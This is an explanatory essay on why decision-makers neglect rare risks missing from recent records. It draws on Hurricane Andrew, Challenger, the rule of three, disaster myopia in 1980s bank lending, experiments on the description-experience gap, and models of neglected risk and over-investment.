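# Why investors and policymakers underweight risks missing from recent data

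## What a record without disasters can and cannot show

Investors, insurers and regulators judge how dangerous an activity is largely from its record, and they know the recent record best. If the worst outcome is rare, the recent record usually does not include it. By 1992, for example, Florida had seen relatively few hurricanes for about twenty years, while the value of insured property on its coast rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. Home insurers there estimated future losses from past ones, adjusted for current trends (Claims Journal, 2012). Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Many weather experts had believed that even the worst US hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion, but Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, put the insured losses from Andrew at $15.5 billion. They count nine companies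 that went bankrupt as a direct result, while Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) cites other counts of 11 and 16.

Why do investors and policymakers give too little weight to dangers that their recent data do not show, and is this as common as the case of Florida's insurers would suggest? Part of the answer is statistical and would apply even to a decision-maker with no biases.

A *tail event* is a rare outcome with very large effects. Examples in Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) include the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the 1973 jump in oil prices, the stock market crash of October 1987, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the financial collapse of 2007–08. *Tail risk* is the chance of a tail event combined with the loss it would cause. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing $15 billion costs $150 million a year on average, although in most years it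 costs nothing. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet.

*Over-investment* means putting more resources into an activity than its true risks justify. How much harm it does depends on *irreversibility*, the inability to withdraw an investment or a technology at acceptable cost once its harm is known. In Florida, insurers could reverse much of their commitment, and within months of Hurricane Andrew, 39 of them announced plans to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies. The houses were an irreversible commitment and stayed on the coast after the risk became clear.

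### Three ways a danger can be missing

Sometimes everyone concerned knows about a danger that is missing from recent data only because it is rare. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that prepares for the "100-year earthquake", one with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and ignores anything rarer. If planning for the 1,000-year earthquake would barely change how far from the fault people should build, ignoring it is reasonable. A city that then suffers the larger earthquake has had bad luck, and the loss alone does not prove the planners made a mistake.

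In other cases people know about the danger and give it too little weight. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the Federal Aviation Administration for failing to act in time on data that showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there. There were no collisions between October 2021 and December 2024, but *Flying* magazine reports more than 15,000 near misses in that period, 85 of them extremely close.

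After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA officials had taken the safe return of earlier flights as evidence that erosion of the booster rockets' rubber seals was acceptable. Hot gas had eroded the seals on those flights, though the design did not allow for any erosion. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

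Sometimes nobody has thought of the harm at all. In *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability*, Bank of England economists Brinley Codd and Gimber point out that people can't assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. They add that omitting the event also distorts the other estimates. For example, a person who has never seen snow will overestimate the chance of rain on a very cold day.

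A *neglected risk* is a possible outcome that decision-makers leave out of their reasoning altogether, rather than one they consider and judge unlikely. Others may have described it well. An *unforeseen harm* is one that investors in a product or technology did not consider when they committed their money.

### The arithmetic of no events

Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of a year without a disaster is 1 − p, so the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n.

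The R Street Institute, a US think tank, gives the example of a banker who works from age 23 to 68. If a financial crisis has a 1 percent chance each year, the chance of 45 years without one is 0.99^45, or about 64 percent. The banker therefore has about a 36 percent chance of seeing a crisis during those years. The results below use the same formula for other yearly chances and for a shorter record of 20 years.

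| Yearly chance of a crisis | Chance of none in 20 years | Chance of none in 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 64% |
| 2% | 67% | 40% |
| 5% | 36% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 1% |

Forty-five years without a disaster are strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10 percent, but very weak evidence on whether the chance is 1 percent or 2 percent, because such a run is only 1.6 times as likely at 1 percent as at 2 percent. That difference still matters to someone deciding how much capital to hold, since doubling the chance doubles the expected loss.

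Asking more bankers adds little evidence about national crises, because bankers of the same generation in the same country have lived through the same years. A thousand of them with 20 quiet years each still have only 20 years of evidence between them.

The formula also shows how large p can be before the chance of n trials without an event falls to 1 in 20. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the event's probability is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it when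 n is above 30.

For the banker who has worked 45 years without a crisis, the upper limit on the yearly chance of one is 3/45, or 6.7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That record is therefore compatible with a crisis every 15 years on average. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 300 years without a crisis.

Feynman found that the space shuttle's working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. To support the managers' figure from flight experience alone, NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. From the 24 earlier flights alone, NASA could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a loss was below about 12 percent per flight (using the exact formula, which is better than the shortcut for so few flights).

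The rule is also easy to misuse in a way that overstates risk, because it gives the highest probability that the data leave plausible, which is usually well above the best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement compounds when someone combines several such limits into one overall risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for being "candid" rather than "conservative", meaning using everything already known about the event along with the count of zero. In an example from Feynman's report, a range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 fairer for mature designs, and somewhat under 1 in 100 attainable with special care. The record of other rockets made such an estimate possible even though the shuttle's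 own record was too short to provide one.

The rule also applies only to the events researchers looked for and the period they observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If 3,000 patients take a drug for six months and none suffers liver failure, the rule puts the risk of liver failure within six months below about 1 in 1,000. It gives no limit for the tenth year, or for a side effect that no one tested for. Nor can it limit the risk of a harm nobody has thought of, because researchers have to name an event before they can count how often it happened.

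People who rely on short records can also underestimate how bad an event can be. Brinley Codd and Gimber consider the 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the United States in the 31 years to August 2001. An official planning for the 95th percentile of deaths in those attacks would have prepared for an attack that killed three people. Adding one more month, September 2001, raises that figure to 13, still a tiny fraction of the deaths on September 11.

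Regulators can underestimate a risk even when they deliberately test for events worse than any on record. In September 2022, yields on long-dated UK government bonds jumped. The bonds' prices fell, and pension funds that had borrowed against them had to find cash or sell. Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament that the largest previous daily rise in 30-year yields since 2000 had been 29 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Regulators and funds had run *stress tests*, which calculate what an institution would lose in a specified bad scenario, whether or not that scenario is in the data. Those tests assumed a sudden rise of at most 100 basis points, but yields rose 160 in a few days. Two weeks later, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Cunliffe said the previous daily record was in the mid-30s and the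 new rise was about 130 basis points over three working days, which was still more than the tests had assumed.

### Why the causes have to stay the same

All of this arithmetic treats p as fixed. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, explain when that is a fair assumption. They separate *risk*, where people know an event's probability with complete confidence, from *uncertainty*, where they know nothing about it. Most real cases lie somewhere between. Events that happen often compared with changes in their underlying causes tend to be closer to risk. A plain may flood only once in 25 years, but if its terrain and climate are stable, a record of several hundred years will hold a dozen or more floods and give a good estimate of the probability. Causes in an economy seldom stay stable that long. By the time of a second banking crisis, the banks, the loans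 and the rules may all have changed, making the first crisis poor evidence about the second.

Understanding what causes an event can make up for a missing record of it. For example, we know the odds of heads on a fair coin without tossing it. Guttentag and Herring think we understand economic causes far too poorly to estimate the odds of rare shocks this way, so they place such shocks close to pure uncertainty.

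Unlike the flood plain, Florida's hurricanes fail the test in two ways. First, Lecomte and Gahagan describe storms as coming in active and inactive periods that last two or three decades or longer. They class the late 1940s to the late 1960s as active and the 1970s and 1980s as inactive. Twenty years of records from an inactive period are a poor guide to an active one. Second, the property in the storms' path had changed, so even an insurer who knew the true frequency of hurricanes would have been wrong to estimate the cost of the next one from the cost of the last.

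In finance, quiet years can themselves raise the danger. According to the R Street Institute, a little under 1 percent of US financial institutions failed per year on average from 1982 on, but the failures came in clusters. None failed in 2005 or 2006, at the peak of the housing bubble. If lenders and regulators relax as the quiet goes on, the hazard rate rises even as the record improves, and the rule of three gives its lowest upper bound on the risk just before the crash.

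### Four views of what happens next

Statistics limits what people can justifiably conclude from a record without disasters. There are four competing views of what they actually conclude and how they then behave.

One view is that people neglect what they have not seen recently, a tendency Guttentag and Herring call *disaster myopia*. Only this view predicts that people will become less cautious even with the older record in front of them, and that a vivid reminder will restore their caution without adding information.

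A rival view is that short records mislead even careful learners. If so, an unbiased statistician with the same data would have made the same forecast, and only longer or better data would have improved it.

A third explanation is that decision-makers know the risk but do not bear the losses. If so, they should be careful with their own money, and they should take more risk with other people's when bonuses reward short-term results or when they expect a government rescue, even if everyone estimates the risk accurately.

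On the last view, people often overweight rare dangers, so neglect is not the normal case and we should expect too much spending on protection. Barberis's *The Psychology of Tail Events* cites home and car insurance, where many customers choose low deductibles (the part of a loss they pay themselves) that are hard to justify given the odds.

A single disaster rarely settles which view is right. Six of the nine insurers that Andrew bankrupted had existed only since the mid-1980s and had never operated through one of Florida's stormy periods, which fits the first view. But eight of the nine held a surplus of between $1.4 million and $4.4 million, and a state guarantee fund protected their customers, so the owners had little to lose, which fits the third view. Neither explanation fits the experts who thought losses could not exceed $10 billion, and their error looks more like the second view.

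There is some evidence against the second view, though. Karen Clark's firm, Applied Insurance Research, had been simulating hurricanes since 1987 instead of extrapolating from recent claims. Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, it estimated that insured losses could pass $13 billion, while the industry's early guesses were in the middle single-digit billions, according to Insurance Journal. Clark (1992) wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew "was not a rare event" and that its wind speeds had nearly matched those of Hurricane Hugo three years earlier. Clark was selling the models, and the estimate came after the storm had struck, so it tested how well the model estimated a storm's losses rather than how often such storms occur. Still, it came much closer to the final $15.5 billion than the industry's guesses, and insurers could have bought the same analysis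 before the storm.

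## The view that people neglect what they have not recently seen

In the 1970s, large international banks lent heavily to governments and companies in developing countries. A debt crisis broke out in August 1982, and several of the biggest borrowers, including Mexico and Brazil, struggled to keep up their payments. Guttentag and Herring used disaster myopia to explain why the banks had taken on so much of this risk. They based the idea on two mental shortcuts that psychologists had already found in people's decisions about rare losses.

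### From fading memory to larger loans

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because people usually recall common events more easily than rare ones. But ease of recall also depends on how long ago an event last happened. A banker who relies on it will think a wave of defaults is less likely after each year without one, even if the true chance has not changed.

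Under the *threshold heuristic*, managers treat a probability as zero once it seems low enough, because they can't think about every possible disaster. The bank then neglects a danger it had considered and judged unlikely, and no longer accounts for it when pricing loans or setting reserves. As evidence for both shortcuts, Guttentag and Herring cite a survey by Kunreuther and colleagues on the insurance decisions of 3,000 homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes.

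Suppose a lender puts the chance of a default wave at 5 percent a year just after one has happened, halves that estimate every ten years, and ignores any chance below 1 percent. If a default wave would wipe out a $100 million loan, the lender should at first charge $5 million a year to cover the expected loss. After 20 years the charge falls to $1.25 million. In the 24th year it drops from about $1 million to nothing, though the true chance may still be 5 percent.

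A bank that neglects a shock it has not recently seen will think lending is more profitable than it is, so it lends more and holds less capital against losses. The shock will therefore do the most damage when lenders think it least likely. Banks are slow to correct the mistake, because one that ignores a shock that comes once in fifty years can do well for decades, and may meanwhile take business from more prudent lenders.

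Many bankers also believed they could see trouble coming and get out in time by declining to renew their short-term loans. That can work for one well-informed bank but not for all banks at once, since a country can seldom repay most of its debt at the same time. Warning signs also had little effect once the loans were large. Guttentag and Herring attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the tendency to dismiss news that makes one's past decisions look bad. Much of the increase in lending just before the crisis came from new short-term loans, some of which ended up helping residents of the borrowing countries move their own money abroad.

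### What the banks had at stake in 1982

The banks' recent record was reassuring. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29 percent of its foreign loans, compared with 0.70 percent of its domestic ones. Foreign lending in the 1920s had turned out much worse. Of some 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two missed any payments during that decade or shortly after it, but by 1937, 84 percent of the bonds issued from 1920 to 1930 were in some degree of default. Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered this had left the business. Those who remained could argue that the world had changed, since the International Monetary Fund had not existed in the 1930s.

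In December 1982 the nine largest internationally active US banks had combined capital of about $29 billion. Their claims on Brazil equaled 48.8 percent of that capital (roughly $14 billion) and their claims on Mexico 45.2 percent (roughly $13 billion), so losing both would have wiped out nearly all of it. Some banks were more exposed than these averages. Eight of the ten largest US banks reported loans to five troubled countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia) that together exceeded their shareholders' equity, and at three banks these loans were more than double the equity.

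Large claims alone do not show that the bankers misjudged the odds, since the same nine banks had even more at stake in Japan (73.3 percent of capital) and the United Kingdom (55.2 percent). Loan prices are better evidence. Guttentag and Herring cite work by Edwards, who used the extra interest that banks charged five Latin American countries to estimate how likely lenders thought a default was. Between 1976 and 1980, the implied probability fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil, and rose significantly only for Venezuela, while the countries' debts grew and their interest payments became more volatile. But banks might have charged less because new competitors were undercutting them, or because they expected a government rescue, so the prices do not isolate how likely lenders thought a default was.

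Another sign of neglect is that banks routinely lent without adequate figures for how much the borrowing country already owed abroad. A lender worried about default would have wanted those figures.

Guttentag and Herring admit that none of this is proof. Nobody can show that a bank is taking too much risk, either before a shock, because its true probability is unknown, or afterwards, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Even if the risk was excessive, disaster myopia is only one possible cause. They compare their position to that of doctors who could recognise a disease by its symptoms before anyone had a test for it. They had written in May 1980 that the chance of a credit shock seemed to be rising, so they were not relying purely on hindsight.

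They also concede in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, even a learner who follows the rules of probability will lower their estimate of the risk with each quiet year. We therefore can't tell from the bankers' falling estimates whether they were forgetful or careful. Better tests come from laboratories, where the experimenter knows the true odds, and from markets where people's behaviour changed even though the available information hardly did.

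### Telling people the odds and letting them sample

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested 100 students at the Technion in Israel on six choices between gambles, three per student. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed a payoff drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press the buttons for free as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

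In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Of the students who were told the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss. Of those who sampled outcomes instead, only 28 percent did.

Across the six problems, the median sampler stopped after 15 draws, about seven from each button. The chance that seven draws from this gamble include no loss is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. Of the 25 samplers, 12 saw the loss less often than its true rate, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at or above that rate, six chose the gamble.

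The students neglected rare gains as well. Among those who knew the odds, 48 percent chose a 10 percent chance of winning 32 over a sure gain of 3, compared with 20 percent of those who sampled outcomes instead. Wishful thinking would not produce that result, because optimists would have taken the gamble.

Psychologists call this difference the *description–experience gap*. People tend to overweight rare events when told the odds, as prospect theory (the best-known psychological model of risky choice) assumes, and to underweight them when they learn from their own samples. Fox and Hadar pointed out in 2006 that much of the gap could be sampling error, since people can hardly give weight to an event that never came up. But Hertwig and colleagues also found a sign of short memory. They split each student's draws into two halves and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final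 choice. The later half predicted 75 percent of choices correctly and the earlier half 59 percent. The odds never changed, so the earlier draws were just as informative as the later ones.

Later work confirms that the gap exists but leaves its size and cause less certain. The main review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, draws on data from 28 publications. According to *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* by Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), the review supports the existence of a gap but shows that its size ranges from very small to very large, and some experiments have found it reversed. Cubitt and colleagues ran their own experiment to test four possible causes separately, including poor memory. When they compared choices directly, only samples with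 too few rare events produced a significant gap on their own. When they fitted a model of risk preferences to the choices, people generally overweighted rare events even after learning about them by sampling. This is a difficulty for disaster myopia, because it suggests that people who have seen a rare event about as often as its probability implies do not go on to neglect it.

Experiments in which people know the odds and still stop acting on them support the view better. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes one in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The experimenters stated the odds, and from the sixth round on they also showed the result of each option. The share of people choosing the gamble rose from 49 percent before any feedback to 65 percent after five rounds of it. The two options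 had the same average loss, so neither choice was a mistake, but no change in the odds justified the switch.

Erev explains the switch by supposing that people rely on only a few past rounds. If an event has a 1-in-20 chance of happening in each round, most samples of 13 rounds or fewer will not contain it, so someone using such a sample will usually act as if the event could not happen.

In experiments with rare, extreme payoffs, people were least likely to make the choice favoured by such a payoff three rounds after seeing it, and most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds after. If memories simply faded, people would avoid a gamble most strongly right after a large loss, and less and less thereafter. The few past rounds that people rely on therefore do not seem to be simply the latest ones. Erev suggests that people look for earlier moments that resemble the present one, such as other times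 when a loss had just occurred, and few such moments exist when losses are rare.

### Acting as if the danger were smaller than one believes

Guttentag and Herring assume that people take more risk because they come to believe the danger is less likely. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, tested that link by asking people to estimate the danger as they gambled. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15 percent chance of losing 20, learning the odds only from the results. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance of the large loss in the next round.

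The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 27 percent, though the loss had come up in about 16 percent of rounds. Taken at face value, this means they expected to lose an average of 5.4 points a round by gambling, well above the 3 points they would lose with the safe option. They chose the gamble 80 percent of the time anyway. Still, students who gave higher estimates tended to gamble less.

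The same researchers surveyed 85 Israeli students about a period of frequent suicide bombings between 2000 and 2002. On a five-point scale, students rated their caution at 3.56 the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. A separate group rated the chance of another attack lower after a fatal attack (2.21) than after a quiet day (3.52). In fact, attacks were almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, although the evidence for that difference was marginal.

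So a reminder can restore caution, as disaster myopia predicts, without raising people's estimates of how likely a disaster is. If bankers are like these students, they may give a supervisor a sensible or even high estimate of the probability of a crisis while lending as if it were close to zero, so their loans would be better evidence of neglect than their forecasts.

### Investors who lived through bad markets

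In *Depression Babies* (2011), Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007 to test whether people who had lived through poor stock markets invested differently. They found that people who had experienced low returns over their lives reported less willingness to take financial risk, were more pessimistic about future returns, and were less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their savings into them.

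The comparison controlled for age and survey year. Controlling for the year matters most here because two people answering in the same year could look up the same history of stock prices. If both used all of it, having lived through the 1930s should not have affected their forecasts. The greater pessimism suggests that personal experience changed what people expected, though the lower willingness to take risk may mean that it also changed their taste for risk.

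Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) point out that economic shocks appear to alter people's investment and spending for decades, and that theories in which investors overweight only the last year or two can't explain this. Disaster myopia may therefore set in mainly because the people who lived through the last disaster retire and younger ones replace them, much as the bankers who remembered the 1930s had gone by the 1970s.

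Experience does not affect everyone in the same way, though. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that the economic growth people had lived through predicted stock ownership among those who grew up in West Germany, but not among those who grew up under communism.

### Flood insurance after a flood

The closest thing to a direct test of this view comes from American homeowners' decisions about flood insurance. Standard home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. The government sets the premiums, which do not go up when a house floods. Maps showing each property's position relative to the flood plain are public, and most communities have decades of flood records. A new flood therefore changes homeowners' experience a great deal but adds little to the information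 already available to them.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance policies per person in US communities from 1990 to 2007, when large floods hit 92 percent of the counties in the data. The study compares each flooded community with its own level in the year before the flood, after removing state trends. The number of policies per person showed no trend before floods. It rose 8 percent in the year of a flood and was 9 percent above the pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

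Several details make it hard to see this as careful learning:

- A second flood in the same community produced the same rise and the same decline.
- Purchases rose about as much after cheap floods as after expensive ones.
- In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much, and the increase lasted six years.
- Those dry communities responded equally whether or not their own flood history resembled that of the flooded place, which is what one would expect if people were reacting to the news coverage itself.

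Gallagher also simulated homeowners who updated their estimates using the full record of floods since 1958. The changes in their estimates could not reproduce the pattern, but a model that gave more weight to recent floods could.

The data include only the number of policies in each community, so residents may have dropped their insurance as the memory of the flood faded, or they may have sold their houses to newcomers who had never seen a flood there. Policies fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were the reason. But the decline in counties where many people moved in each year did not differ significantly from the decline elsewhere.

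The pattern also doesn't show which level of insurance was right. Few people in flood-prone areas buy flood insurance voluntarily. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* cites a federal estimate that only 17 percent of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had it. But most policies cost 30 to 40 percent more than the expected damage, so some homeowners may have had good reason to go without. Buying a policy after a flood and dropping it a few years later is harder to justify, when neither the price nor the danger has changed much.

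### Professionals with historical data

The students could learn the odds only by pressing buttons, whereas a banker in 1975 could have read about the defaults of the 1930s in Mintz's 1951 study. In that respect the bankers were more like Gallagher's homeowners, or the people in Erev's experiment who knew the odds and increasingly chose the gamble anyway.

But bankers cannot trust historical data the way participants in an experiment can trust a stated probability of 10 percent. A banker who disregards the 1930s may have good reason to think that conditions have changed. Rare events in the laboratory are also more frequent than systemic crises, which a banker may never see in a whole career. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare, and their least likely payoff had a 2.5 percent chance, so a participant could encounter it in an afternoon of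 pressing buttons.

Professional training may not remove the problem, because professionals have seen more uneventful cases than anyone else. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 in 14,000 children. Parents and doctors can both read that figure, but doctors have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure, so they may give the risk less weight than parents do. Hertwig and colleagues did not test this on doctors. Discounting the rare event may lead to a better decision about the vaccine, but the same tendency could mislead a loan officer who has seen a long run of repaid loans.

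The number of people prone to neglect also matters. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) describes a dispute over whether underweighting in repeated choices comes from a general reliance on small samples or from a strongly short-sighted minority. A cautious majority on a bank's credit committee could outvote such a minority, but cautious lenders in a loan market could not stop the most optimistic ones from offering borrowers better terms.

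Large organisations can in principle guard against shocks their members have forgotten, by giving some staff the job of limiting exposure to them. Guttentag and Herring doubt that this works well when good times last, because loan officers bring in visible profits and gain influence while the staff who set limits lose it. They think government supervisors are better placed to resist this tendency, but only if they deliberately look for possible shocks instead of checking whether a bank is healthy today. In the years before 1982, US supervisors shared the banks' optimism. They eventually made banks measure their exposure to each country and report the largest figures to their directors, but by then the exposures were very high.

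## How a neglected risk leads to over-investment

In the 1980s, investment banks began selling collateralized mortgage obligations, securities built from pools of home loans and intended as substitutes for government bonds. Their known weakness was that homeowners refinance when interest rates fall, so buyers get their money back early and lose the high interest they expected. The banks designed some of these securities to be nearly immune to early repayment, as long as homeowners behaved as they had in the past. In the early 1990s the Federal Reserve cut rates sharply, early repayments rose far above anything on record, and even the best-protected securities fell steeply in price. Investors dumped them and went back to government bonds.

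*Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) tries to explain several such episodes, including this one. Guttentag and Herring had argued that lenders who forget a shock will lend too much. The newer model shows what determines how much lending is excessive and why the correction can be so sudden.

### A model that leaves out the worst outcome

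The model has three possible futures: growth, a downturn and a recession. Growth is the most likely and recession the least. A risky project pays most in growth and least in a recession. A safe project pays the same in all three, but only a limited amount of it is available.

Investors in the model want to save, and they value a future payment at its lowest possible amount, so they want safe bonds, which are in short supply. Intermediaries such as banks, which do not mind risk, can create more safe claims by promising investors a fixed amount from the risky project's payoff and keeping the rest. If everyone considers all three futures, the intermediaries can promise only as much as the project would pay in a recession. Those claims are safe, and creating them makes the intermediaries better off without making anyone worse off.

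Gennaioli and colleagues then assume *local thinking*, meaning that people consider only the outcomes that come to mind most easily. Here those are the two most likely outcomes, so at first everyone ignores the recession. The downturn is then the worst outcome anyone considers, and intermediaries promise investors everything the project would pay in a downturn, which they could not pay in a recession.

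If bad news later points to a recession more than to a downturn, the recession can become the second most likely outcome. Everyone then thinks about growth and recession and forgets the downturn. Investors realise that their claims might not pay in full and try to exchange them for real bonds, so the price of the claims collapses. In this model, the price collapses because too many claims were issued. This can happen even if nobody is in debt, whereas in many accounts of financial crashes prices collapse because indebted owners have to sell.

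### One project, tested twice

In one version of the model, intermediaries also decide whether to build the risky project. The numbers below are illustrative but satisfy that version's assumptions. Investors will pay $1.20 today for each dollar they are sure to receive later. A safe bond pays $1.25, so it sells for $1.50. Each dollar invested in the risky project pays as follows.

| Outcome | True chance | Chance as people see it | Project pays | Promised to investors | Investors receive |
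|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 50% | 65% | $1.10 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Downturn | 27% | 35% | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Recession | 23% | 0% | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.40 |

The project's true average payoff is $0.858, but people who ignore the recession estimate it at about $0.995. Both figures are below the $1 cost, so nobody would build the project for its payoff alone. People build it because intermediaries can sell "safe" claims on it.

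Each claim promises $1.25, like the bond. Per dollar invested, the recession payoff of $0.40 can back 0.32 claims, while the downturn payoff of $0.80 appears to back 0.64. People who ignore the recession therefore create twice as many claims as the project can support, and in a recession each claim pays half what it promised.

Investors pay $1.20 for every dollar of safe payment, so the intermediary makes 20 cents on each dollar it promises. It builds the project if the average payoff plus this profit exceeds the $1 cost, or E(y) + (θ − 1) × y_min > 1. Here E(y) is the average payoff, θ is the 1.2 that investors pay for a safe dollar, and y_min is the worst payoff that anyone considers.

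- With the recession ignored, the result is 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 1.155, so the project passes.
- With the recession counted, it is 0.858 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.938, so the project fails.

About 0.14 of the gap between the two results comes from overestimating the average payoff, and 0.08 comes from promising too much.

Neglecting the recession also increases the size of the investment. Selling the claims raises 96 cents for each dollar invested, so the intermediary needs only 4 cents of its own money. With one dollar, it can build $25 worth of a project that should not be built. Investors who considered the recession would have provided at most 48 cents per dollar invested.

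Suppose the bad news has a 50 percent chance of appearing if growth is coming, 51 percent if a downturn is coming and 61 percent if a recession is coming. When it appears, the true chance of a recession rises only from 23 to 27 percent, but that is just enough to make a recession more likely than a downturn. The perceived chance of a recession jumps from zero to 36 percent, and the price of a claim falls from $1.50 to $0.75. Intermediaries value a claim at about $1.03 and would like to buy, but they have already put all their money into the project.

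People in this model ignore the third most likely outcome whatever its probability, so they ignore a recession with a 23 percent chance. If that chance were below about 13 percent, and the other two outcomes kept their relative odds, the project would be worth building even after counting the recession, though people who neglected it would still issue too many claims. A rarer recession has to be more severe to make the project a mistake. If the project paid only $0.20 in a recession, for example, it would be a mistake whenever the chance of a recession was above about 4 percent.

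### Who loses, and why informed sellers don't prevent it

For each dollar invested in the project, investors pay $0.96 for claims that could pay as little as $0.40 each. Investors value a claim by its lowest payment, so these claims are worth only $0.48 to them, and they lose $0.48. The intermediary receives the $0.96 plus an average payoff of $0.858, and repays $0.708 on average. This leaves it with $1.11, a gain of $0.11, even though it misjudged the project.

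The intermediary can lose along with the investors. If investors paid only $1.05 for a safe dollar, the project would still seem worth building, at a return of $1.035 per dollar, but the intermediary would actually get back 99 cents.

An intermediary that knows about the recession will not necessarily invest less. It could keep its cash and buy claims cheaply after the bad news, but in the example that would earn at most about 35 cents per dollar on average. Putting the dollar into the project earns $2.75, because investors provide most of the money and bear the loss in a recession. With less favourable numbers, an informed intermediary would keep some cash and issue fewer claims. It would also refuse to build when investors paid only $1.05 for safety, because it would lose money itself, but its knowledge does not protect investors who are willing to overpay.

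Real investors do not care only about the worst possible payment. Gennaioli and colleagues report similar results with more ordinary risk aversion, and say that neglect can still lead to too many claims. But the extreme assumption makes prices fall much further on slight news, and guarantees that the new claims do more harm than good when people neglect a risk. With milder risk aversion, the net effect could be good or bad. If investors in the example valued claims by their average payment, they would lose about 11 cents per dollar invested instead of 48. The project would still turn each dollar into 86 cents.

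Another objection is that everyone in the model makes the same mistake. Sethi, in *Rationality and Fragility in Financial Markets*, finds this as implausible as assuming that everyone forecasts correctly. Investors disagree, and prices mostly reflect the beliefs of those who have recently made the most money. The criticism is fair, but the influence of these investors may make neglect more likely in practice, since banks that ignore a rare shock can make the most money until it happens.

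### How good news causes the neglect

The three-outcome model does not explain why people neglect a fairly likely loss, or why they do so more in a boom. *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) presents a later model that attributes this to *representativeness*, the tendency to give too much weight to outcomes that resemble recent evidence. The model has two outcomes, a good one and a loss. The representative outcome is the one that has become more likely since the previous period. People multiply the odds of the other outcome by a number δ between 0 and 1. A careful learner has a δ of 1, and someone with a δ of 0 ignores the other outcome completely.

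Suppose people first put the chance of a loss at 30 percent and then receive four pieces of good news. Under the model's updating rule, a careful learner lowers the estimate to 0.3/5, or 6 percent. Someone with a δ of 0.1 is also right to lower the estimate, but lowers it too far, to about 0.6 percent, or about a tenth of the careful learner's estimate.

The same habit delays people's response to bad news and then exaggerates it. Suppose people with a δ of 0 next see 16 pieces of good news and one piece of bad news. Together, these make a loss slightly less likely, so people keep ignoring it. With 15 pieces of good news and one of bad, a loss would become slightly more likely, and they would treat it as certain. The careful learner would put the chance of a loss at 5.9 percent in the first case and 6.2 percent in the second.

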